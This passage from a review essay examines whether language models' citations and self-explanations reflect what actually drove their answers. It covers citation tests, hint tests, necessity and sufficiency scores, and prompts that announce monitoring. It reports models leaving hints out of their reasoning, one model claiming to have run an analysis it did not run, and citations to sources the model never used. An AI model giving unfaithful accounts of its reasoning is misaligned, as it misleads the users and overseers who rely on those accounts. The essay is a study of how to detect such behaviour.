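Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.60 when it sees only the cited sentences and 0.15 when it sees everything except those sentences. The reward is log(0.60/0.15), or about 1.4. If the model can produce the statement just as easily from memory, both probabilities are 0.60 and the reward is zero. The reward is also zero if an uncited passage contains the same fact, even if the model used the cited one.

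Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model in training whenever planted words influence which source it cites. This would take few resources, but the model might learn only to ignore stray words at the end of a passage.

### Inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that cause it to add a citation. They gave the model simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. The prompt told the model to cite only a relevant document.

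Their method, activation patching, copies internal values from one run into the other at a single location and measures the effect. At the end of the answer, the model can either open a square bracket, which begins a citation, or write a full stop. The score shows how far the copied values restore the preference for the bracket:

Score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means that patching that location restores half the difference.

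An early part of the network appears to mark the word "Uganda" when it occurs in both the document and the question. Many later components build on that mark. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could restore it. The model's internal state at the answer ("Kampala") was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the citing components by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers.

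This gives post-rationalization a plausible mechanism, because it suggests that the model could decide to cite by matching names while producing the answer some other way. But it doesn't show that this happens, because van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model arrives at the answer and so can't say how much the two processes overlap. A model that read the answer from the document could also sensibly start by noticing that the document is about Uganda. The main experiments use only one document per question, so they test whether the model cites, not which of several sources it chooses.

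The division between memory and sources may be too simple. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) examined two Llama models as they wrote citations in long reports. The parts of the network associated with stored knowledge were more active when the source supported the claim than when it didn't. The researchers suggest that the models use this knowledge to confirm what is in the source. But they sorted the citations by whether the source supported the claim, so their results don't show which sources the models used.

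### What a moved citation proves

Critics can object that a moved citation shows only that the model is sensitive to wording. After planting, the cartoon summary does contain "Heath Ledger plays the", and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the summary could count as following that instruction, and they didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies. The second run also doesn't show what happened in the first. The model may have read the passage about Ledger, used it and cited it correctly in the first run, then attached the wrong number to the same answer in the second.

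The objection is right that neither the 14% nor the 57% is an estimate of how many ordinary citations point to sources the model didn't use. But the test undermines the assumption that a citation marks the source of an answer, because four copied words were sometimes enough to change the citation when the answer and its real support stayed the same.

A page's formatting also affects whether newer models cite it. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer from search results where at least two pages supported the same fact. They rewrote one of those pages either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, keeping its facts the same. The structured version received an average of about 0.5 more citations per answer. When they reran identical inputs, 15% of GPT-5.4's decisions about whether to cite a page changed. A planting test on such a model would need repeated control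 runs, because some citations would change even if the inputs didn't.

A more direct test changes a fact in the source, which is the first of the two conditions that Wallat and colleagues propose. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, wherever it appeared in the passages, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original value must have taken it from memory. When the edited passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages. It did answer 1967 when another set gave that date for the first iPhone.

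In the cases that Abbas and colleagues could classify, six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters repeated the original value from memory, instead of following the passages, 1.2% to 15.7% of the time. The four larger models attached a citation to 89–100% of these answers, about the same as for answers that followed the passages. The rates depend on how believable the false date is.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
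|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the first row is the best guide to how often these models ignore a believable source. Small editing mistakes also affect the rate. Abbas and colleagues at first left the true date in the passages' titles, and correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

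These results are more reassuring than the planting test. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, and it followed the edited passages for 191 of those. Knowing an answer evidently doesn't stop the model from using a source that disagrees. But when the source and the model's memory agree, as they usually do, either could produce the original answer, and the test can't show which one did.

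Abbas and colleagues also report that an automatic check of citation support detected answers from memory no better than chance. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explains ordinary use well, but it doesn't fit their experiment, in which the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory matched the value in the cited passage, so comparing the numbers would have caught them all. The result is better evidence of that checker's weakness than of how models choose citations.

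Removing a document is another way to test its influence. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) gives a single example in which one cited source had little effect on the answer while seven uncited ones changed it. The method counts a document as influential if its effect is at least the median for that question, so about half the documents usually qualify by definition. Removal also can't distinguish a source the model didn't use from one it used whose facts also appear elsewhere.

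Abbas and colleagues tried to identify answers that came from memory without editing anything, by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages. Even when the method performed best, fewer than half of the answers it flagged had come from memory. It mostly detected what the model already knew, which is different from what the model used to answer.

The hospital in the first example would therefore do better to change 5 mg to 4 mg in a test copy of the guideline and ask the assistant again. If the assistant still recommends 5 mg and cites the guideline, doctors shouldn't expect its advice to change when the guideline does.

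## Whether the features a model names are the ones that drove its answer

When the input is a row of data, the evidence is a named feature instead of a passage. A tester can change the feature's value, just as the hospital could change the dose in its guideline. Unlike a document, a row lists every feature the model could have used, so the tester can also check the features that the explanation leaves out.

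### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers studied this problem before language models routinely explained their own answers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. Earlier work had often confused the two. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this wouldn't need the explanation.

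Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains its answers by highlighting random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because the highlights are more convincing when the answer is right, but the highlights never show what the program relied on.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, had already proposed two scores that involve no human judgement. Suppose a model gives answer j for a text x and highlights the passages r as its reasons. With m(·)ⱼ as the probability that the model assigns to j, the scores are:

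comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

If the probability of the model's answer is 0.90 with the whole text, 0.40 without the highlighted passages and 0.85 with only those passages, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. Faithful highlights should have high comprehensiveness and near-zero sufficiency. Negative comprehensiveness means that the probability rose when the highlighted passages were removed.

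In the benchmark, the most plausible highlights were not always the most faithful. On film reviews, highlights from attention weights, which control how a network combines words, matched human highlights better than LIME's did (0.417 against 0.280). But removing LIME's highlights reduced the model's confidence more (0.187 against 0.129).

Developers can also raise these scores without improving the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that changes the model's output only for texts with missing words. On one dataset, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's performance on complete texts.

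For free text, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to rewrite each question with one concept changed, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptoms. It then compares each concept's effect on the answers with how often the explanations mention it. When GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, it preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman in 70%, although she was now the other candidate. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

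### Necessity and sufficiency scores

*Necessary or Sufficient?*, by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (2026), is the most direct test of whether the features a model names drove its answer. It gave language models two tasks with 100 synthetic cases each. In advisor recommendation, the model matched a client, described by 18 features such as age and financial goals, with one of 13 financial advisors. In prompt monitoring, it rated a prompt's risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards (a jailbreak). The model also had to name, in order, the three features that had influenced it most.

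Pawar and colleagues then measured the necessity and sufficiency of each feature f. To measure necessity, they changed only f, replacing its value with the most different valid one in the client profiles and deleting the risky passage in the prompts. To measure sufficiency, they kept f and masked the other client features or deleted the other risky passages. They ran each altered input three times.

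PN(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x₋f) ≠ y]

PS(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x₊f) = y]

Here y is the model's original output, M(x₋f) is its output when f has changed, and M(x₊f) is its output when only f remains. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and n is the number of runs with a valid response.

Suppose the model originally recommended Advisor 4 and named the client's age as a reason. Three invented trials of each kind might come out as follows.

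| Trial | Age changed, everything else kept | Age kept, other client features masked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advisor 9 | Advisor 4 |
| 2 | Advisor 9 | Advisor 11 |
| 3 | Advisor 4 | Advisor 11 |

Changing the age altered the recommendation twice, so PN = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. Age alone reproduced the recommendation once, so PS = (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33.

The two scores can differ completely, and neither is the correct one. The traffic record has a high packet rate and many source addresses, and two simple rules for it illustrate this.

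| Rule | PN of each feature | PS of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Attack if either value is high | 0 | 1 |
| Attack only if both values are high | 1 | 0 |

An explanation that names both features would be faithful to either rule, but a tester who measured only necessity would reject it under the first rule, and one who measured only sufficiency would reject it under the second.

### What the models named and what they left out

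The main results are averages over eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

| Measure | Advisor recommendation | Prompt monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's ranking with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the model's ranking with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Responses that left out a feature more necessary than one they named | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses that left out a feature more sufficient than one they named | 58.1% | 8.9% |

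The correlations compare the order in which the model named its three features with the order of their scores. A perfect match gives 1, and random orders average 0. With three features and no ties, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5. The rankings for advisor recommendation were therefore better than chance, but on average worse than if every response had one such swap. The correlations varied widely between models. On necessity in prompt monitoring, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.711 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.014.

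Four of the "eight models" are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort, so GPT-5.4 supplies half of each average. Counting it once would lower the sufficiency correlation for advisor recommendation from 0.354 to about 0.30 and barely change the other three correlations.

The omission rates also need to be compared with chance. There are 816 ways to choose three features from 18, so if no scores tied, a random choice would almost always omit a feature stronger than one it included. The observed rate of 57.6% is far better than that. In prompt monitoring, there was much less to omit. If a prompt has three risky passages and the model names all three, it omits nothing. If there are four, a random choice of three would omit a stronger one 75% of the time. If half the prompts had four risky passages and the rest had three, random naming would produce an omission rate of about 37.5%, so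 the observed 25.8% is less impressive than it looks.

In advisor recommendation, the three named features had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed ones. The models evidently picked features that mattered, but they had been asked for only three, and several others mattered about as much. An analyst could reasonably treat the named features as relevant but shouldn't assume the others can be ignored.

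The pattern in prompt monitoring was more worrying. When a jailbreak attempt was present, the models named it more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the score more. A supervisor who counted the named risks to learn what was raising the scores would have focused on the wrong risk.

### More reasoning effort

GPT-5.4 left out fewer features with high sufficiency scores as its reasoning effort increased. The ranking correlations for advisor recommendation, shown in the last two columns, did not improve steadily.

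| Reasoning effort | Omissions, advisor recommendation | Omissions, prompt monitoring | Necessity correlation | Sufficiency correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

Pawar and colleagues conclude that more reasoning is associated with better selection of features, though not with consistently better ordering. The apparent improvement in selection could instead arise because a model that reasons longer weighs more features together, so that no single feature is enough to reproduce its answer. All the sufficiency scores would then be close to zero. Since an omission counts only if the unnamed feature scores strictly higher, the omission rate would fall even if the model were no better at naming its reasons. Average sufficiency scores at each level of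 effort would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Stable names

Before the main experiment, Pawar and colleagues compared 13 prompt formats. All asked for three ranked features, but they differed in numbering, tone and layout, and three told the model about the evaluation. Twelve let the model describe the features in its own words. The thirteenth required it to choose from a fixed list of names (either the 18 client fields or the eight risk categories).

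They then compared the fixed list with a matching prompt that left the wording free. They measured positional instability, the share of the three positions whose text changes when the model receives the same input again.

| Task | Own words | Fixed names |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommendation | 0.929 | 0.235 |
| Prompt monitoring | 0.858 | 0.240 |

Much of this drop may come from wording. If a model answers "age, savings, retirement plans" in one run and "the client's age, investible assets, planning for retirement" in the next, instability is 1 because all three positions have changed, although the features are essentially the same. A fixed list removes such differences. Even with the list, almost a quarter of the positions changed between runs.

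Pawar and colleagues state that this stability doesn't show that the named features match the model's behaviour. A model that named the packet rate for every traffic record would have an instability of zero, even on records where the answer depended on something else. They chose fixed names because a tester has to know which field to change, and phrases such as "overall financial situation" don't correspond to a specific field. For the same reason, they didn't measure necessity and sufficiency for the free-wording formats, so the comparison can't show whether fixed names made the explanations more or less faithful.

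Fixed names are still useful for traceability, as is the feature anchoring in the Turku study. An analyst can count how often a name occurs across a thousand decisions, and test it.

Besides supplying names, the prompt in the main experiment told the model to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different, and whether that feature alone would determine the outcome. The necessity and sufficiency scores measure these same two things, so the modest correlations came from models that had been told what to look for. Pawar and colleagues also tried four more elaborate prompts, which told the model either to simulate changes to the input, break the decision into parts before ranking, combine several attempts, or criticise and revise its ranking. None consistently brought the rankings closer to the necessity scores.

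Prompts made more difference in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, a study of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models to score how much each field had contributed to the decision. They then removed the highest-scoring fields step by step and measured how quickly the matching got worse. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B, asking for reasoning steps or supplying ten worked examples made the field scores significantly more faithful than a plain prompt did. These differences largely disappeared when the models scored individual words. The choice of prompt hardly mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

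Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, which would have required many repeated predictions on altered records. In several answers it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Programs that actually alter the records and check the model's decisions produced much more faithful scores, but they require far more calls to the model, one for each alteration.

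Training may do more than the wording of a prompt to get models to name the factors that drove their answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a reward for mentioning a factor if and only if changing it changes the decision, so a model can't earn the reward by listing every factor. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that models could report fairly accurately how much weight they had learned to give different attributes. Training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other decisions.

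### What can go wrong when testers change the input

Changing one feature at a time can produce a case that could never occur. Suppose a client has a high net worth and large investible assets. Lowering only the net worth to the bottom of its range creates a person who can invest more money than they own. The model's training data probably included few such people, so its answer may reveal more about how it handles contradictions than about how it weighs net worth. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that answers to unfamiliar inputs can depend partly on chance factors in training, such as a network's random starting values.

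A tester could change related features together, for example by lowering assets along with net worth. The profile would be realistic, but the test would no longer isolate net worth. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes this as a choice between two questions, since preserving the usual relationships between features changes what the test measures. Matton and colleagues report that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

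The scores also depend on what replaces the original value. In a check with two Claude models, necessity for the first, second and third named features was 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 when Pawar and colleagues substituted a very different value, and 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254 when they wrote "unknown". It is reassuring that the features ranked in the same order both times, but all three scores were lower with "unknown".

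Another check in prompt monitoring replaced a risky passage with a different one expressing the same kind of risk. The risk score changed in 31% of trials for the first named feature, 33% for the second and 31% for the third, even though the feature was still present. Some of these changes may reflect differences in how serious the passages were. But a one-point change counts as much as a jump from 1 to 5, so part of the measured "necessity" may just be sensitivity to wording.

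The choice of replacement can decide which explanation method scores best in a comparison. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) tested several methods on images of handwritten digits and found that replacing missing parts with zeros favoured the method that also used fixed default values, while a different replacement favoured a different method. The programs that did well on record matching probably had a similar advantage, because they calculate their scores by altering records and the test also alters records.

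In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) consider tests that remove words from the input unreliable for language models. They point out that a model can give different answers to the same input, and that removing a comma can change its output. Some models still identify the sentiment of a text after a tester has removed every word that expresses it. But Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged answer can count against an explanation that credited the missing words. A control like Khan and Bhuyan's would allow for the variation between runs.

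Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid artificial inputs by using pairs of real records that differ in one or two features. A second model predicts how the first will answer on the other record, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. Their measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

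NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions from 72.5% to 82.05%, so NSG is 9.55/27.5, or about 35%. NSG was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11% to 37%. These results are more encouraging than the omission rates, but most of the gain didn't depend on a model explaining itself. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. Rewording the prompt to describe Qwen3-32B as an assistant, a professional or a specialist didn't help. Its NSG stayed between 26% and 30%, a difference within the margin of error.

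Explanations improved predictions on average, but in 5–15% of cases they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 was given a choice between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it swerved, contradicting its explanation.

All these tests examine a single decision, but many AI systems reach a conclusion over several steps. Suppose an agent first narrows 13 advisors to three by location and then chooses among them by the client's age. A tester who changes the location only at the second step will find no effect, and an explanation that names age will pass the test. A client who asks why the agent never suggested a better-qualified advisor in another city needs evidence from the first step.

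## Whether prompts change the evidence used or only the evidence reported

An instruction to cite evidence can change what a model bases its answer on, or only how it explains the answer. Suppose a model classifies traffic by the number of source addresses but cites the packet rate when explaining its answers. If an analyst prompts it to name the feature behind each statement, the model might start weighing both features. Or it might keep relying on source addresses, and either start naming them or still cite the packet rate, but with exact figures.

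The analyst gains something in the first two cases. In the third, the explanation looks more traceable but misleads as much as before. The analyst can't tell the three cases apart by reading the output, but can with an intervention test that tracks the explanation as well as the answer.

### The hint test

In a hint test, the tester asks a question and records the answer, then asks the question again with a cue that points to a different option. If the answer switches to that option, the cue probably influenced the answer, and the tester looks for an acknowledgment of this in the model's written reasoning. The cues in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) include a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata containing the answer, and grading code that accepts only one option.

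Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and found that such cues shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

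Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most acknowledgements.

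### Three prompts and 9,154 trials

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) used the hint test to compare prompts in 9,154 trials with 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The questions were multiple-choice, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. Some hints were metadata tags marking an option as verified, and others reported the belief of a user who was usually correct.

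The main experiment compared three system prompts over 5,788 trials.

| System prompt | Trials | Responses that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 1,908 | 20.7% |
| The same, with a notice that the reasoning is monitored | 1,911 | 21.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to look for hints, report them, and say whether to follow them | 1,969 | 100% |

The difference between the first two prompts isn't statistically significant. After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints. Under the first prompt, 99.4% of the replies were yes, and Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them.

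When Mehta gave models the third prompt with questions that contained no hint, they still reported a hint in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%). Another experiment measured accuracy over 660 trials.

| System prompt | Mentioned the hint | Chose the hinted wrong option | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 51.4% | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| Monitoring notice | 45.9% | 35.0% | 44.1% |
| Instruction to report hints | 86.4% | 53.2% | 27.7% |

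Mehta advises against the third prompt for most uses. On this reading, a prompt can force models to report what influenced their answers, but the reports are unreliable and the answers get worse.

### What the word search counted

A program counted a response as acknowledging the hint if it contained any of a list of words and phrases, including "hint", "tag", "metadata", "notice" and "note that". It would therefore count a response that said "I see no hints in this question" or one that merely repeated the instruction ("First I will check for hints"). The third prompt makes both kinds of response more likely. "Note that" also appears in ordinary reasoning, which could inflate the figures for the other two prompts.

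Mehta didn't have people check the program's decisions, so nobody knows how many of the 150 responses it counted as false reports of a hint were correct statements that there was no hint. This uncertainty weakens both the 100% and the 68.2%. Some responses did falsely report a hint. For example, when asked for the largest mammal on Earth, Claude Opus 4 described the obviousness of "blue whale" as a possible hint. The control is still informative because the instruction alone produced a rate of 68.2%, so the presence of a hint added at most 32 points. That is far less than you would expect from the jump from 20.7% to 100%, although the control used only some of the models.

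Word searches can also miss relevant statements. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls the questioner knowledgeable without using the word "professor".

The 20.7% figure has a different problem because it covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. If a misleading hint didn't affect a model's correct answer, an explanation that leaves it out may still be faithful. Every response to the third prompt counted as an acknowledgement, so all the responses that didn't acknowledge the hint came from the other two prompts. In Mehta's breakdown, 2,101 of those 3,819 trials (55%) ended in a correct answer with no mention of the hint, and only 382 (10%) ended in the hinted answer with no mention of it.

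The follow-up question also doesn't show that models withheld anything. The hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked about it, so a model could find it by rereading. The published counts also conflict. Under the first two prompts, only about 33 responses failed to confirm the hint, yet the breakdown lists 317 that followed it and then "denied" it. Those models may have admitted seeing the hint but denied that it influenced them, though the definitions don't make this clear.

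The rate at which models chose the hinted option rose from 29.5% to 53.2%, and this measure doesn't depend on a word search. Mehta didn't use matched questions for the three prompts, so some of the rise may come from harder questions under the third, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The instruction therefore probably changed what the models used as well as what they reported, and made them rely more on misleading material. It told them to state whether they would follow the hint, which presents following it as a reasonable choice. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then picked Sydney because a tag marked that answer as confirmed by the system.

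This also explains the loss of accuracy. The hints were all wrong, so any prompt that made models defer to them would lower the score. The same prompt might have raised it if the hints had been correct.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. A model's computation involves a vast number of interacting values, and a few sentences can describe only part of it, so an explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false.

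Researchers ran tests on three small models in which the prompt hinted at an answer. As in earlier research, at least 80% of the explanations accompanying hinted answers didn't mention the hint. The researchers then checked whether those explanations affected the answers. In one check, they replaced the whole explanation with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so the model had been relying on the text it wrote. Further analysis suggested that a hint can influence the answer through an explanation that doesn't mention it. A model that sees "the professor thinks it's C" may write an argument for C without mentioning the professor, and the argument then helps produce the answer.

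Zaman and Srivastava also asked how often a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated up to 128 explanations per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one model and the professor hint, the score approached 0.9 with 16 explanations. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that many explanations that appear unfaithful are only incomplete. For metadata and visual hints, extra explanations made little difference.

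A model can have a high faithful@16 score even if it rarely mentions the hint. If 128 responses followed the hint and only 16 mentioned it, the score would be about 0.90, but a user who receives one explanation would have a one-in-eight chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

The objection succeeds against the claim that an omission proves an explanation false, but it matters less for traceability. If the professor's opinion led the model to argue for C, an analyst who reads the argument still can't trace the conclusion back to the professor, whether the explanation is unfaithful or only incomplete.

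### Separating influence from disclosure

Later designs avoid some of Mehta's problems. *CRoS* (2026) counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint and then gets wrong in the way the hint suggests. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. *CRoS* also uses a language model instead of a word search to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

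In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction very close to an evidence requirement. In one condition, the system prompt told the model to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how each source had shaped the answer. The model saw cues about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. For example, a user might ask about a county vote on resettling refugees, while Slack messages or emails reveal the user's politics.

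Their main measure is the share of answers that follow the preference while the reasoning contains no decision to do so:

Unrecorded following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

A prompt can lower this figure in two ways, as these invented results show.

| | Answers that follow the preference | Of those, reasoning records the decision | Unrecorded following |
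|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| The instruction improves reporting | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| The instruction reduces influence | 25% | 60% | 10% |

Under the ordinary prompt, all 15 models followed cues without recording them more often when the cues came from a tool than when they came from the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. If this gap were only a reporting habit, telling models to attribute their sources should have closed it. The instruction narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four, with no clear change in the other four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded following rose for cues in the user's message, which is not an improvement. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models improved as intended, by following cues from tools without recording them less often. The rate fell by 4.5 points for GLM 5.2.

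Gema and colleagues report the instruction's effect only as this combined measure, so the results don't show whether it changed the models' reporting, their use of the preferences or both. Even so, a reasonable-sounding demand for sources can increase the amount of influence that goes unrecorded. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning had smaller and equally mixed effects.

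### Evidence that only the reporting changes

In some experiments, requiring evidence greatly changed the text when the model had no new evidence to use. In *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education*, Hung, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 about preparing teeth for fillings. They wrote four versions of each of ten prompts, and half of the 40 included the sentence "Please cite peer-reviewed dental research." GPT-5 gave citations in 19 of 20 responses to prompts with that sentence and 5 of 20 responses to prompts without it.

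The model had no documents or web access, so any references had to come from its training. Hung and colleagues recorded only whether citations were present, not whether the papers existed or supported the claims. Five raters gave the responses with the evidence requirement higher scores for factual quality, but showed no reliable agreement on that measure. The raters could see the citations, which may also have influenced their scores.

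The responses with the requirement were also longer, and a longer answer has more room for references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a control that uses two prompts. One asks for at least two academic citations, and the other asks for an answer of similar length but doesn't mention citations or sources. Comparing the two separates the effect of requesting citations from the effect of length. The dental study had no such control, although length alone is unlikely to explain an increase from 5 to 19.

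Models also cite irrelevant evidence when given it. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model audit 60 passages of AI policy. Yoo gave it each passage with a package of evidence about how another model had processed the text, and told it to cite an item only if it directly supported a finding. In a control condition, the package came from a different passage.

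The reports contained an average of 10.13 citations with the right package and 9.65 with the wrong one, so a supervisor who counted citations would have seen almost no difference between relevant evidence and noise. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5 for correctness and for misuse of evidence. With the wrong packages, 39 of 60 reports scored at least 4 on both, and only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The auditor could still read the policy passage, which is presumably why it got so much right.

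Yoo changed the package but kept the instruction the same, so the study can't show what effect the instruction had. A small model told to cite only direct support still cited material about something else.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether prompt wording changes how much a model's answers depend on its individual reasoning steps, by having DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the sentiment of 100 texts. Telling the model to explain why each step was necessary raised the average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6 but barely changed the dependence score, which was 15.4%, against 14.1% with the standard prompt.

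The study concludes that faithfulness is a property of the model, not the prompt, but its other comparison undermines that conclusion. When the prompt told the model to go through the indicators of sentiment one by one, the dependence score rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. That prompt did change how the model reached its answers, though few users would accept such a loss of accuracy.

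### Evidence that the use changes too

*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) is the study most favourable to prompting. It uses Matton and colleagues' measure, which compares how much each concept affects the answer with how prominent it is in the explanation. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. McMillan and colleagues compared several prompts on questions about social stereotypes and on medical exam questions.

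| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini, stereotypes | Llama 8B, stereotypes | GPT-4.1-mini, medical | Llama 8B, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no examples | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Ten worked examples | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Answer first, then explain | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Reason first, score the answer separately | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Hide key details, reveal only those requested | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

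McMillan and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that prompting strongly influences faithfulness. Each score comes from only 20 questions, and even the two scores furthest apart in the first column have overlapping 90% intervals (0.32 to 0.91 and −0.06 to 0.54). The best prompt also changes from column to column. For example, explaining after the answer gave GPT-4.1-mini its lowest medical score and Llama 8B its highest.

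The last prompt in the table replaces key details with placeholders, asks the model which ones it needs, and then has it answer with only those details visible. This limits what the model can use, whatever it later reports. The prompt scored very slightly higher than the ordinary prompt in one column and lower in the other three, but with 20 questions the study could easily have missed an improvement.

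Better evidence comes from experiments on when the model receives its source text. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026), models wrote their reasoning from one version of a passage, then had to answer from a second version with a different correct answer. One pair of passages gave different birthplaces for the television host Jimmy Fallon. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B followed the second passage instead of its outdated reasoning.

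| How the model had to answer | Followed the current passage |
|---|---|
| Continue from the earlier reasoning | 14.1% |
| Continue, with an instruction to check the reasoning against the passage | 12.9% |
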